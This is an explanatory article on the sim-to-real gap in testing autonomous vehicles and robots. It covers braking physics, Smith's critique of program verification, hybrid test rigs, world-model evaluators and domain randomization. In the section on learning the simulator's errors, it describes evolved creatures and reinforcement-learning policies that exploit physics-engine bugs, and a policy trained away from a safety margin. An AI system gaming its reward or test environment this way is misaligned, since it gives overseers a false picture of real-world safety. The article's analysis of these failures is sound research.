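# Simulation-based validation and the sim-to-real gap in testing autonomous systems

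## What a simulated test can and cannot show

Simulation-based testing means running an autonomous system in a simulator, a computer program that stands in for the world, and inferring from the system's behaviour there how it will behave in the real world. The simulator computes what the system would observe and how the surroundings would respond to its actions. The system may be a walking robot, the software that drives a vehicle or, more recently, an AI agent working with simulated users and websites. It acts according to a policy, which is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns observations into actions.

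Engineers both train and test policies in simulators, for much the same reasons. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, point out that a modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and can repeat an experiment exactly, which no physical robot can do. Testing cars on the road to find failures also exposes other road users to those failures, and a change to the software may mean gathering the evidence again. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, add that road driving alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A simulator can have a child run out from behind a parked van ten thousand times, at a slightly different speed each time, without putting anyone at risk.

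For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies. Two of them stressed moving tests into simulation because physical testing is expensive, slow and potentially hazardous, but they kept physical tests for questions about hardware behaviour, communication delays or sensor effects.

A scenario is one test case, which describes a place, its conditions and the other actors' behaviour over a short time. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, hours) in which the designers intend an automated vehicle to operate, and it largely determines which scenarios are relevant. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it observes next. If the car brakes late, the pedestrian is larger in the next camera frame. In a replayed recording, the frames stay the same whatever the software decides. Lambertenghi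 and colleagues report that an input can cause a failure in one of these two kinds of test but not in the other.

### What the simulator computes

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards an obstacle, and its emergency braking software has to stop it in time. Aljalbout and colleagues describe problems of this kind as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model. The state is everything relevant about the situation, including the car's position and speed, the obstacle's position and how slippery the road is. The actions are the brake commands. The transition dynamics determine how the state and the chosen action lead to the next state. The observation model determines what the sensors report in a given state. This information is usually incomplete. For example, a camera gives a fair idea of distance but a poor one of friction. The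 software's policy for choosing actions therefore works from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the car might be in. The reward could be 1 if the car stops short of the obstacle and 0 if it does not.

J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, with later rewards counting somewhat less. J depends on the environment as well as the policy. The real transition dynamics and observation model are not available as code, so the simulator's developers approximate them with physical models and numerical integration. These approximations and the choice of roads, weather and traffic form the environment model, which is the set of assumptions about the world, written or unwritten, that the test contains.

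For the brake, the important assumption is a single number. Tyres can slow a car at a rate of at most μg, where g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. From speed v the shortest stopping distance is therefore

v² / (2μg).

The braking distance is about 14 m on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) and about 38 m on an icy road (μ = 0.3), and it can be longer on bare ice. If the software starts full braking when 20 m of clear road remain, the car stops with nearly 6 m to spare on the dry road but reaches the obstacle at about 10 m/s (37 km/h) on the icy one.

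A car that drives safely on dry roads but fails on wet ones will pass every test in a simulator that contains only dry roads, however many tests are run. This is true even if the simulator has no bugs and models dry asphalt accurately.

### Two gaps and two kinds of wrong verdict

People in the field use the phrase "sim-to-real gap" loosely for this sort of problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that terminology partly overlaps or is inconsistent across software engineering, robotics, computer vision and vehicle engineering. Two quantities in particular need to be kept separate, and Aljalbout and colleagues define both.

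The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. For the dynamics, one takes the states and actions that occur in reality, measures how far the simulator's prediction of the next state diverges from what really follows, and averages; the same procedure works for observations. Its many sources are a subject of their own. The performance gap concerns one particular policy, and is the difference between its expected results in the two places:

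|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|.

The size of the reality gap does not determine whether simulated and physical tests reach the same verdict. In the braking example, the outcome changes at a friction of about 0.57, where the stopping distance is 20 m. If the simulator assumes 0.8 and the road really has 0.7, the car stops in 16 m instead of 14, but the verdict is the same. A small modelling error can also have a large effect. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy trained in simulation can score well by exploiting modelling inaccuracies, so it may succeed only because of an error that would hardly matter to another policy. A more realistic simulator therefore does not automatically give more trustworthy tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues make a similar complaint about the research literature. Of the 235 studies they mapped, 76% try to reduce the gap, but reducing it does not by itself show that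 simulated and physical tests reach the same verdict.

The formula for the performance gap needs some care as well. It is an average, and averages are kind to rare disasters. Suppose one emergency stop in fifty happens on ice. Leaving the discounting of later rewards aside, J_sim is 1, J_real is 0.98 and the gap is a modest-looking 0.02, all of it collisions. A small gap is also no sign of a good system. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising the gap, but a car that crashes equally often in both places has a gap of zero. (They obviously want good performance too; the equation just doesn't include it.)

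The absolute value also hides the direction of the error, which a tester needs to know. A simulator that is more forgiving than the real world produces false confidence, meaning a simulated pass where the real system would fail. One that is harsher, or that has an error that happens to cause a failure, produces false alarms, meaning simulated failures that would not occur in reality. The dry-road simulator gives false confidence about an icy road, while a simulator fixed at μ = 0.3 would give a false alarm about a dry one. False alarms cost money because engineers chase defects in the simulator, believing they are fixing the car. But a failure prompts someone to investigate, which may expose the simulator's mistake. A pass rarely does, so false confidence can last until the car drives on ice.

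### Smith's argument

The dry-road simulator illustrates a problem that predates self-driving cars. In *The Limits of Correctness*, addressed to a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) discussed program verification, the branch of computer science that aims to prove mathematically that programs are correct. He thought "correct" was the wrong word.

Anyone who builds a computer system starts from a model of the problem, which has to leave things out to be usable. For example, a traffic-light controller may treat vehicles as metal objects that trigger a detector under the road, so bicycles, which contain too little iron to trigger it, wait at red. In terms of this model, the designers write a specification, which describes the behaviour they want, and a program, which describes how to produce it. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program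 will satisfy the specification. It therefore shows that two formal descriptions agree, and Smith proposed calling this "relative consistency".

Two things can still go wrong. First, the specification may fail to capture what people wanted. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it always returns 1 and 14, which is provably correct because nobody thought to exclude 1. The second problem is deeper. The specification and the program rest on the same model, and the proof doesn't show that this model fits the world in which the system lands aeroplanes and administers drugs.

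His main case is the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a radar system that signalled a missile attack on 5 October 1960, just after it began operating at Thule in Greenland. The moon had risen into the beam. A radar works out distance from the delay of an echo, and a very late echo can look like the quick return of something near. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, and looked on the screens the way missiles at a much shorter distance might have looked.

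The designers had thought about false echoes. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that in November 1957 the Air Force required the network to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Stone and Banner's *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* describes research on these problems, including echoes from the aurora. But in *BMEWS*, a technician's memoir of Thule, Gene McManus (1996) recalls that the engineers had apparently not considered that their beams would reach the moon and come back.

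The episode does not appear to have come very close to catastrophe. Smith credits the common sense of the people who assessed the threat. According to Ray and to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues for the Defense Department, the system predicted no points of impact, and the air defence command treated the alarm as false. (Stone and Banner date the episode to 6 September, which is hard to reconcile with Ray's date of 1 October for the start of the site's operation.) The argument still holds, because it requires only that the model was wrong in a way that mattered. There is no reason to think that a proof of the warning program's correctness against a formal specification would have taken the moon into account.

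Engineers modified the radar to ignore the moon. Then vehicles driving near the antennas set off false alarms, as did signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. Satellites and their fragments caused the next false alarms, which the engineers dealt with in July 1961. The Air Force had written its requirement for the system a month after the launch of the first satellite, so these objects had been accumulating in orbit while the system was being built.

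### From proofs to simulated passes

Smith extends the argument to simulations, which "are defined in terms of models" and so also leave the relation between model and world untested. In the braking test, the driving software is the program, "stop before the obstacle" is the specification, and dry-road physics is the model. A pass shows that the software meets the specification inside the model, but only in the runs tested, whereas a proof would cover every case the model allows.

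In *Limiting Program Verification*, a direct reply to Smith, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin objects that some programs need no imitation of the world. For example, a program that computes greatest common divisors is about mathematics, and one can prove it correct, hardware faults aside. This seems right, but it doesn't help much here, because Ladkin concedes that missile warning is a different kind of case, and driving surely is too.

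His other objection matters more for simulators. He argues that if people had access to the world only through their models, they could not tell whether a model usefully resembled it, but often they can. Aerodynamicists test a tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel because they know which properties of the airflow carry over to the full-sized aircraft. Judging a model's fit requires some independent access to the thing modelled, and engineers have that access to cars and roads.

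The analogy between a proof and a simulated pass weakens here, because a simulator makes predictions in metres and seconds that can be checked with a real car on a real track. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes hundreds of tests with matched road layouts and obstacle positions, run in four settings: pure simulation, a physical vehicle in a virtual environment, mixed reality that combines physical driving with virtual elements, and the real world. Mixed reality came closest to reproducing the failures of the real system. This kind of work fits Smith's view that acting in the world gives feedback on one's model, and that programs mostly earn acceptance by proving reliable in the setting they were built for. The moonrise provided such feedback within days.

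Still, comparing a simulator with real measurements tests it only under the conditions in which those measurements were made. A hundred stops on a dry track would confirm the simulator's figure of 14 m, but the car would still slide into the obstacle on ice. Aljalbout and colleagues give friction as an example of the physical parameters a simulator has to get right, and some of these are difficult to measure precisely and change over time.

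A tester can state the result as a conditional. Ladkin recommends this form for systems that depend on human operators, where the claim is that if the operator does their part, the system behaves as required. For the brake, the claim would be that if the car is going no faster than 15 metres per second, full braking starts with 20 m of clear road, and friction is above about 0.57, the car stops in time. Simulation can establish a conditional like this, although here algebra is enough. Somebody still has to measure whether the friction on a given road on a January morning is above 0.57, or else restrict the operational design domain to dry weather and give the car a reliable way to detect when it has left that domain.

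## Choosing what the simulator models and how

To test the claim about the emergency brake, which takes the start of full braking as given, a simulator needs the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle and the friction of the road, but no camera images. To test whether the car detects a pedestrian in a dark coat early enough to start braking at 20 m, the simulator needs to model the headlights, the coat and the camera well, but the tyre model hardly matters.

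The builder therefore has to start from the claim the simulation is meant to support and how the result will be used. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that finding failures, comparing two versions of the software, deciding whether a car passes and estimating its risk on the road all need different evidence. A simulator whose roads are all slightly too slippery may still rank two braking programs correctly, but its crash rates will be wrong.

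### Six components

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, and the builder can make a separate decision about each. (An ECU, or electronic control unit, is a computer built into the vehicle. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.)

| Component | Simulated | Recorded, or rebuilt from recordings | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario: road, weather, light | a hand-built road with weather settings | road geometry from maps, aerial images or driving logs | a test track, or a chamber with artificial rain and fog |
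| Actors: other road users | traffic that follows rules or a learned model | movements taken from driving logs | other vehicles, or a live pedestrian |
| Perception: sensors and their output | rendered images, computed lidar returns | stored camera and lidar data | live sensors |
| Localization: the car's estimate of its own position | the exact position, with or without added error | stored positioning data | a live satellite receiver and motion sensors |
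| Actuation: steering, brakes, vehicle motion | equations of motion | a model fitted to measured responses | a car on a track or test bench |
| ECU/control: the driving software and its computer | the software on an ordinary computer | a timing model fitted to a real processor | the vehicle's own computer |

Lambertenghi and colleagues count a stored camera frame as real perception, even though no car moves during the test. Such frames are enough to check whether a detector finds pedestrians, but not for a closed-loop test. Of the 235 studies, 48 simulated all the components that Lambertenghi and colleagues grouped as scene, sensing and control, three used real content for all of them, and the rest mixed the two. Thirty-seven of the combinations occur in only one study each. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that a company "tested the car in simulation" until they check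 each row of the table to see which components were simulated.

Builders can also leave a component out, as 105 studies did with localization and 99 with actuation. This is fine if the claim doesn't depend on that component. But if the planning software receives a perfect list of nearby objects, the test doesn't show how the planner would handle the faulty list that real sensors produce.

### Physics engines, driving logs and reconstructed scenes

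The conventional simulator combines a physics engine with rendered sensors. Its input is a description of the world, including shapes, masses, friction coefficients and light sources. The engine computes forces and motion in small time steps, and a renderer produces the camera images and lidar returns. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator of this kind, appears in 45 of the 235 studies, more than any other. Engineers can directly edit parameters such as the friction coefficient, which is a great advantage of this approach. Its typical error is to produce sensor data that are cleaner than real data. Aljalbout and colleagues list lens flare, rolling-shutter distortion and the way different materials reflect laser light among the effects that such simulators omit or reproduce poorly.

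Replay recreates traffic from a log of what a car's sensors recorded and where everybody went, so the details are accurate and nobody has to invent them. However, the other road users were reacting to the car that made the recording, and the tested car may behave differently. Suppose the recording car slowed at a junction and the van behind it slowed too. If the tested car slows a second earlier, the recorded van keeps its old speed and drives into it, causing a false alarm. Replay can also create false confidence. If a cyclist swerved to avoid the recording car, the cyclist will swerve in every replay, even for a tested car that gave no warning of its turn. Some builders replace the recorded road users with models that react, often learned from logs, and the quality of the reactions then depends on the model.

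Camera images raise a similar problem, since a log contains no picture taken from one metre further left. Neural rendering can produce one by fitting a three-dimensional representation of the scene, such as a cloud of small translucent blobs called 3D Gaussian splats, to the recorded images and then rendering the scene from positions the camera never occupied. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can partly check such a reconstruction against the source recording. The method is less reliable far from the recorded route, where the log contains no observations to work from. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, reports visual breakdowns there, though it does so while introducing a rival method.

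### Where the reality gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to dozens of causes and name a symptom for each. Physical contact is among the worst causes. Real materials deform under pressure, friction varies with sliding speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. To save time, most physics engines treat contact as a few points with a simplified friction law. The symptom is that a gripper holds a cup securely in the simulator but drops it in the laboratory.

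Even a good equation needs the right numbers. If a robot's arm is heavier than its simulated counterpart, the policy will overshoot or undershoot.

Numerical integration causes errors even when all measurements are exact, because a physics engine updates speed and position at intervals instead of computing continuous motion. Suppose the interval is 0.1 seconds and the road has a friction coefficient of 0.56, so that the real car needs 20.5 m to stop and hits the obstacle. If the program updates the speed first and uses the new, lower speed to move the car, the simulated car stops after 19.7 m and passes the test, which makes the simulator too forgiving. If the program moves the car before updating the speed, the error is about as large in the other direction, and the simulator is too harsh. Shorter intervals shrink the error, but small errors can accumulate over long tasks.

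Simulated sensor noise is usually easier to filter out than real noise. Many simulators add to each reading an independent random error whose typical size is constant, which a policy can largely remove by averaging readings. Real errors depend on temperature, motion and the surface in view, and successive readings tend to be wrong in the same way, so averaging removes much less of the error. Policies trained on such simulated noise can therefore fail with real sensors.

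Most simulators let a motor respond instantly, but real motors, power electronics, communication links and computers all introduce delays. Arango, Gutiérrez-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Sim2Real Gaps*, warn that driving software often runs on a powerful server during simulation and on a slower on-board computer afterwards. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the braking car needs 19.1 m to stop, so it passes the test. If the brakes take effect 0.1 s late, the car travels another 1.5 m before it starts to slow and hits the obstacle at about 10 km/h. Robots with unmodelled delays move jerkily or become unstable, especially at high speed.

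Some causes of the sim-to-real gap develop after the test. A battery's voltage falls under load and with age, which reduces the torque the motors can produce, so a robot can't complete a movement it could only just manage in simulation. Joints also loosen and materials fatigue. A simulator that matched the robot when it was new may no longer match it a year later, even if neither the simulator nor the robot's software has changed.

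Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Simulated people tend to follow fixed paths with a few basic reactions, and a policy can exploit that. If simulated drivers always give way, a car that forces its way into traffic will look safe and efficient.

The test procedure can also differ. A simulator can place an object at exactly the same spot before each attempt and report every collision perfectly, which is not possible in a laboratory. Laboratory robots also often have protective limits on their movement that the simulator lacks.

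### Real parts in the loop

When a component is hard to model, engineers can use the real one instead. They name the resulting rigs after the real part. In model-in-the-loop testing, both the driving logic and the surroundings are computational models. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual driving software in a simulated environment. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical equipment, such as the vehicle's ECU, which receives simulated inputs and adds its own processing delays to the test. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses a whole car on a track or test bench, with some or all of its surroundings simulated. Mixed-reality rigs also combine real and simulated parts.

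In one such rig, described by Arango and colleagues, the driving software sends commands to a real electric car, which moves and transmits its position to CARLA, where a virtual copy of the car makes the same movement. CARLA generates the surroundings and obstacles and sends the resulting observations back to the driving software, which chooses the next command. The test therefore combines real tyres, motor and brakes with simulated obstacles. The researchers call this parallel execution and use it as a stage between pure simulation and driving in the real world.

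The labels leave out important differences. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe AD-VILS, a rig with a physical vehicle and computer but simulated traffic and sensor inputs. Sim-on-Wheels also uses a real car, but it keeps the real sensors and adds virtual traffic participants. Both rigs can provide evidence about braking. Testing how well the camera works in low sun requires a setup like Sim-on-Wheels, and even there the pedestrian the camera is supposed to detect is artificial.

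Real parts also capture only the conditions present during the test, so a test on a dry track doesn't show how the car behaves on ice. The connection between the car and the simulator can add further error. If the virtual car lags 50 milliseconds behind the real one at 15 metres per second, it is 75 cm out of place.

### Learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings to generate what would be observed next. When it serves as a simulator, it takes one or more recent images and the action the policy has just chosen, then generates the next images, which go back to the policy. Nobody has to write equations for a crumpled towel or build a digital copy of each kitchen. The alternative, testing on real robots, is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts.

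Waymo built its driving world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional environments, and adapted it to produce camera and lidar data together. Engineers can use driving commands to try a different route through a recorded event, scene layouts to place other road users and set the traffic lights, and text prompts to change the weather or time of day or create a new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Because Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, the model can generate situations that Waymo's cars never recorded. Lidar is harder, since Waymo had to transfer what the model had learned from flat video to a sensor that measures depth. Waymo's announcement reports no measurements of how closely simulated driving matches real driving, and it is hard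 to see how anyone would check the simulated lidar data for events as rare as a tornado.

More evidence exists for robot arms, which can attempt the same task in reality. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) ran policies inside a video model and used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to judge the results. The system, WorldGym, preserved the ranking of the policies. It imitated the arm's movements well but had trouble simulating realistic object interaction, which determines whether a grasp succeeds.

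Later results look better. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, from 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies, each with the same 90 real sessions for comparison. In that experiment, however, the world model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, and predicted the later images. The policy apparently never responded to a generated image, so errors in the images could not affect its actions as they could in a closed-loop test.

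A world model's predictions can also correlate highly with real results and still have large errors. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), the correlation is high when policies that do well in reality also do well in the model. Suppose three policies succeed in 20, 40 and 60% of real attempts, and the world model predicts 40, 60 and 80%. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is right, but every prediction is 20 percentage points too high.

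Several world models do err in this direction. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models compared made the tasks easier than they were in reality, though the sample was small, with three tasks, three policies and five real attempts at each combination. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes baseline models that showed the task as completed after a failed grasp. A line fitted to their predictions implies that a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would appear to succeed 91% of the time. (The true rates came from a conventional simulator, so this experiment leaves out the gap between that simulator and a real robot.) The models thus overrate the worst policies most, and those are the policies a safety test most needs to catch. *DreamTrue*'s own model roughly halved the average error, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage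 points.

In a study by Ma and colleagues, a world model's quality as an evaluator depended mainly on whether it followed the robot's actions faithfully over a long sequence, and less on short-term visual realism. They collected 324,000 generated segments from more than 100 teams in a public competition and chained them into complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments. Annotators compared the outcomes with those of real robots, and gave more credit to a distorted video with the right outcome than to a clean one with the wrong outcome. GigaAI, the company behind the study, was also presenting its own world model, but researchers with a different purpose reached a similar conclusion about driving.

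### When a learned simulator's verdict should count

Oefinger and colleagues argue that engineers must show a world model is reliable before using it to evaluate an autonomous system. In a conventional simulator, engineers can check the tyre model and the sensor model separately against measurements. A world model has no such parts, and there is often no recording to compare with the new futures it generates.

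World models are trained on driving recordings, most of which show what human drivers chose to do, and human drivers seldom swerve hard towards a kerb. If the tested policy does so, the world model has to generate the consequences from very few examples. The training data supports its predictions only where the policy's behaviour overlaps with the recorded behaviour, and a policy that behaves in unusual and dangerous ways is likely to fall outside that overlap.

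They propose five levels, and a developer must supply the evidence for each level before claiming the next. At the two lowest levels, the simulator's verdicts do not count as evidence. They tried part of this scheme on two openly available driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), using 400 clips covering eight manoeuvres.

| Level | Evidence required | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | the video resembles real footage | distance from real video 151.3 | 159.4 (lower is better) |
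| L1, action-robust | different actions lead to correspondingly different results | correct manoeuvre in 33% of clips | 54% (chance: 12.5%) |
| L2, envelope-declared | stated limits on conditions and duration, realistic reactions within them, refusal outside them | stays close to the commanded path for 1.6 s | 3.2 s |
| L3, failure-attributable | a way to tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | no measurement | no measurement |
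| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | measured agreement between simulated and real outcomes within the limits | no measurement | no measurement |

Vista produced the more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. Anyone choosing by appearance would have picked the worse test instrument. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the team generated Epona's videos itself and used published ones for Vista. It still shows that a model can produce more realistic video yet follow commands less well, though two models are too few to show how often this happens.

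Both models performed poorly in absolute terms. They clear L1 because the rule requires only a result significantly above chance, yet Epona performed the wrong manoeuvre in nearly half of the clips. The durations in the L2 row also rest on a generous limit, an average error of up to 1.8 m. That is half the width of an American traffic lane, and a car that far off to the side would be straddling the line. An emergency stop from 15 metres per second takes 1.9 seconds on dry asphalt and 5.1 seconds at a friction coefficient of 0.3, so Vista's duration is too short for either stop and Epona's covers only the dry one. Both models were also poor at following commands to start or stop. L2 involves more than these durations, but Oefinger and colleagues did not check the reactions against measured physics or test whether the models could recognise unfamiliar conditions.

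The contrast with conventional simulators seems somewhat overstated, because they too have been checked only under conditions where someone took measurements. Still, the formula for stopping distance gives an engineer a reason to expect a particular result at an untested level of friction, while a world model gives no comparable reason.

The robot studies provide the kind of evidence L4 requires, and Oefinger and colleagues cite WorldGym as an example, but a correlation alone does not show that a simulator meets the lower levels. This matters because, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), agreement depends on which policies were tested, and a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. Requiring declared limits therefore seems right, but is not yet practical.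 Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general method for declaring the limits and reliably detecting inputs outside them, and that the order and sufficiency of their levels remain untested.

### Fidelity, speed and control

More accuracy usually takes more computing time. Cutting the interval in the braking simulation from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds reduces the error from about 75 cm to about 7.5 cm but takes ten times as many steps. World models involve a similar tradeoff. Many generate an image by refining random noise in several sampling steps, and using fewer steps makes tests faster. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares five world models on three robot policies. With only two sampling steps, the models whose internal representation came from image reconstruction alone ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. Those trained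 to capture change over time kept the right order. Speeding up a simulator can therefore change which policy ranks higher, so someone who validated the slow version needs to check the fast one again. Rigs with a real car can't run faster than real time, and each additional parallel test needs another car.

Simulation methods give the tester different kinds of control over the scenario. Replay offers little control. A physics engine lets the tester set the coefficient of friction to exactly 0.57 and repeat the run at 0.56. A world model offers great variety but often less precision. A prompt can cover the Golden Gate Bridge in snow, but none of the three controls Waymo describes sets the coefficient of friction. Builders can combine methods to add precision. OmniDreams, a system described in the same survey on video, generates the sensor data inside the driving simulator AlpaSim, whose services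 handle traffic and physics.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest treating a verdict as unresolved when a plausible discrepancy between simulation and reality could reverse it, and directing further measurements, better models or physical tests to those cases. The braking car has almost 6 m to spare on a road with a friction of 0.8, so a coarse time step or a slightly late brake makes no difference, but at 0.6 it has only 90 cm, so such errors could change the result and the test should be run on a track.

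## Training in simulation for use outside it

A developer can train a braking policy instead of writing it by hand. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the policy to increase the reward it receives for the results. Suppose the reward is large for stopping short of the obstacle, with a little extra for every metre driven before braking, to discourage the car from braking for every distant object. In a simulator with a constant friction of 0.8, the best policy brakes when 14.3 m of road remain, the shortest distance in which the simulated car can stop. On a real road with a friction of 0.7, a car using this policy hits the obstacle at 19 km/h.

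The software that started braking at 20 m would have stopped the vehicle on that road with more than 3 m to spare. This margin had made a small error in friction harmless, but training removed it because it added no reward in the simulator.

### Learning the simulator's errors

Optimization can also exploit errors that nobody knew were there. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs by repeatedly selecting and varying the most successful ones. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim and jump. His physics engine used a simple method of numerical integration that worked for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when something moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Jumping creatures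 exploited a bug in the collision code by knocking parts of their own bodies together, which threw them into the air.

Sims used evolution and most robot policies now come from reinforcement learning, but both methods keep whatever raises the simulated score. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which agents trained by reinforcement learning also exploited a physics engine. On a real robot, such a policy may only perform worse, but it may also make the robot unstable and dangerous to people nearby. If the simulator had too little friction, the policy may have learned motor commands that are too weak to move the robot at all.

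### Domain randomization

If a policy can profit from the errors of one simulator, a developer can train it in many simulators with different errors. This is domain randomization, and it works as follows:

1. Choose the simulator parameters to vary, such as friction, masses, delays or the brightness of the lamps. Together they are called ξ.
2. Choose a probability distribution p(ξ), for example friction spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9.
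3. At the start of each training episode, draw a value of ξ from p(ξ) and set the simulator to it.
4. Run the policy for the episode, adjust it to increase its average return, and go back to step 3.

The objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ J(π, ξ) ],

where J(π, ξ) is the expected total reward in a simulator with parameters ξ, and E stands for the average over p(ξ).

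One simulator is too few for a statistical reason. Training selects the policy that scores highest in the simulators it uses, and part of that score comes from a chance match with those particular simulators. The score therefore always overestimates the policy's performance, by an amount that Muratore and colleagues call the simulation optimization bias. On average, this bias shrinks as the number of simulators grows. But the result concerns performance in new simulators drawn from the same p(ξ), so it applies to the real world only if the real world resembles such a draw.

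The developer must decide which parameters to vary. In the braking example, varying the car's mass would achieve nothing, because mass cancels out of the formula for stopping distance. The effort needed to estimate the average also grows exponentially with the number of parameters varied.

*SimVLA* (2026), a paper on training a robot to handle objects in kitchens, gives an idea of current ranges. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper describes rotating the camera by up to 5 degrees and starting the robot anywhere in the room. The coefficient of static friction, which resists the start of sliding, ranges from 0.7 to 1.0, and the coefficient of sliding friction ranges from 0.5 to 1.0, so the robot never trains on a contact with a friction of 0.4. If the simulator draws the two coefficients independently,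 sliding friction exceeds static friction in 30% of draws, the reverse of the usual order in real materials. According to Muratore and colleagues, most methods do draw each parameter independently, and most cannot guarantee that the combinations are physically possible.

### Appearance and dynamics

Visual randomization changes what the system observes, including colours, textures, lighting and camera position. Dynamics randomization changes how the world responds to actions, by varying masses, friction, delays or motor strength. The two kinds place different demands on a policy. A robot should grasp a cup the same way whether the table is red or green, so a policy can learn to ignore the colour. A slippery cup needs a firmer grip than a rough one, so the policy has to compromise between the two or work out which it is holding.

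Realism matters less for appearance than for physics. Training with random colour patterns not found on any real object has made object detectors more reliable, but Muratore and colleagues found no research suggesting that impossible physics, such as a negative mass, helps.

Developers usually randomize the dynamics once per episode. If a simulator resized every cube in a stack at each time step without moving them, the cubes would separate or overlap, and the physics engine would push them about in ways no real stack moves. Appearance can change more often. In experiments with vision-language-action models, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that randomizing for every image worked consistently better than randomizing once per episode. It also compared appearance (background, lighting and stray objects on the table) with spatial factors (table height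 and camera position). The spatial factors contributed most to success, and varying all five factors together gave the best results on the real robot.

Good settings are still difficult to predict. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) trained 60 policies to lift a small cube, using 20 settings for visual randomization, and spent more than 130 hours testing policies on a real robot arm. In one round of tests, the policies lifted the cube in an average of 32% of attempts, and kept it raised until the end in only 18%. Testing one policy took over an hour, so trying every setting on the robot is impractical.

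### From noisy simulations to a robot hand

The practice of randomizing simulations during training is older than deep learning. In 1992, Rodney Brooks warned that controllers could adapt to effects that exist only in simulation. Jakobi and colleagues addressed this in 1995 by adding random noise to simulated sensors and motors during training. Muratore and colleagues consider the result arguably the first transfer of a learned robot controller from simulation to reality. In 1997, Jakobi proposed that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" simulations are, provided that the controllers evolve to work reliably in them. This proposal contains the central insight that a controller can't depend on a detail that keeps changing, but it can't be literally true, since a simulator without obstacles would not teach a robot to avoid them.

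Later researchers varied the simulator's own parameters instead of only adding noise. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate objects for a robot to grasp. They used only simulated images with randomized appearance, and the network worked on real camera images. In 2018, Peng and colleagues randomized the simulator's dynamics to train a robot arm to push an object.

The first version of OpenAI's robot hand, in 2018, learned to turn a block in its fingers entirely in simulation, with friction, joint damping and appearance all randomized. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* reports that the real hand managed a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, compared with 0 for a policy trained without randomization.

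In 2019, OpenAI trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube and automated the choice of ranges. The training program started with narrow ranges and widened each one as long as the policy kept performing well. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the solution needed 15 turns of a face, but in only 20% for the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. These figures come from ten trials, so they are rough. Muratore and colleagues credit the hand's success to careful engineering of the simulator and a policy with memory, as well as to randomization. The widening procedure relied on performance in simulation, so it measured how much variation the policy could tolerate, not how much the real world contains.

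Researchers still routinely use domain randomization, as *SimVLA* shows, and *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents that use software tools. In recent work, researchers disagree about how wide the randomization ranges should be.

### The cost of wide ranges

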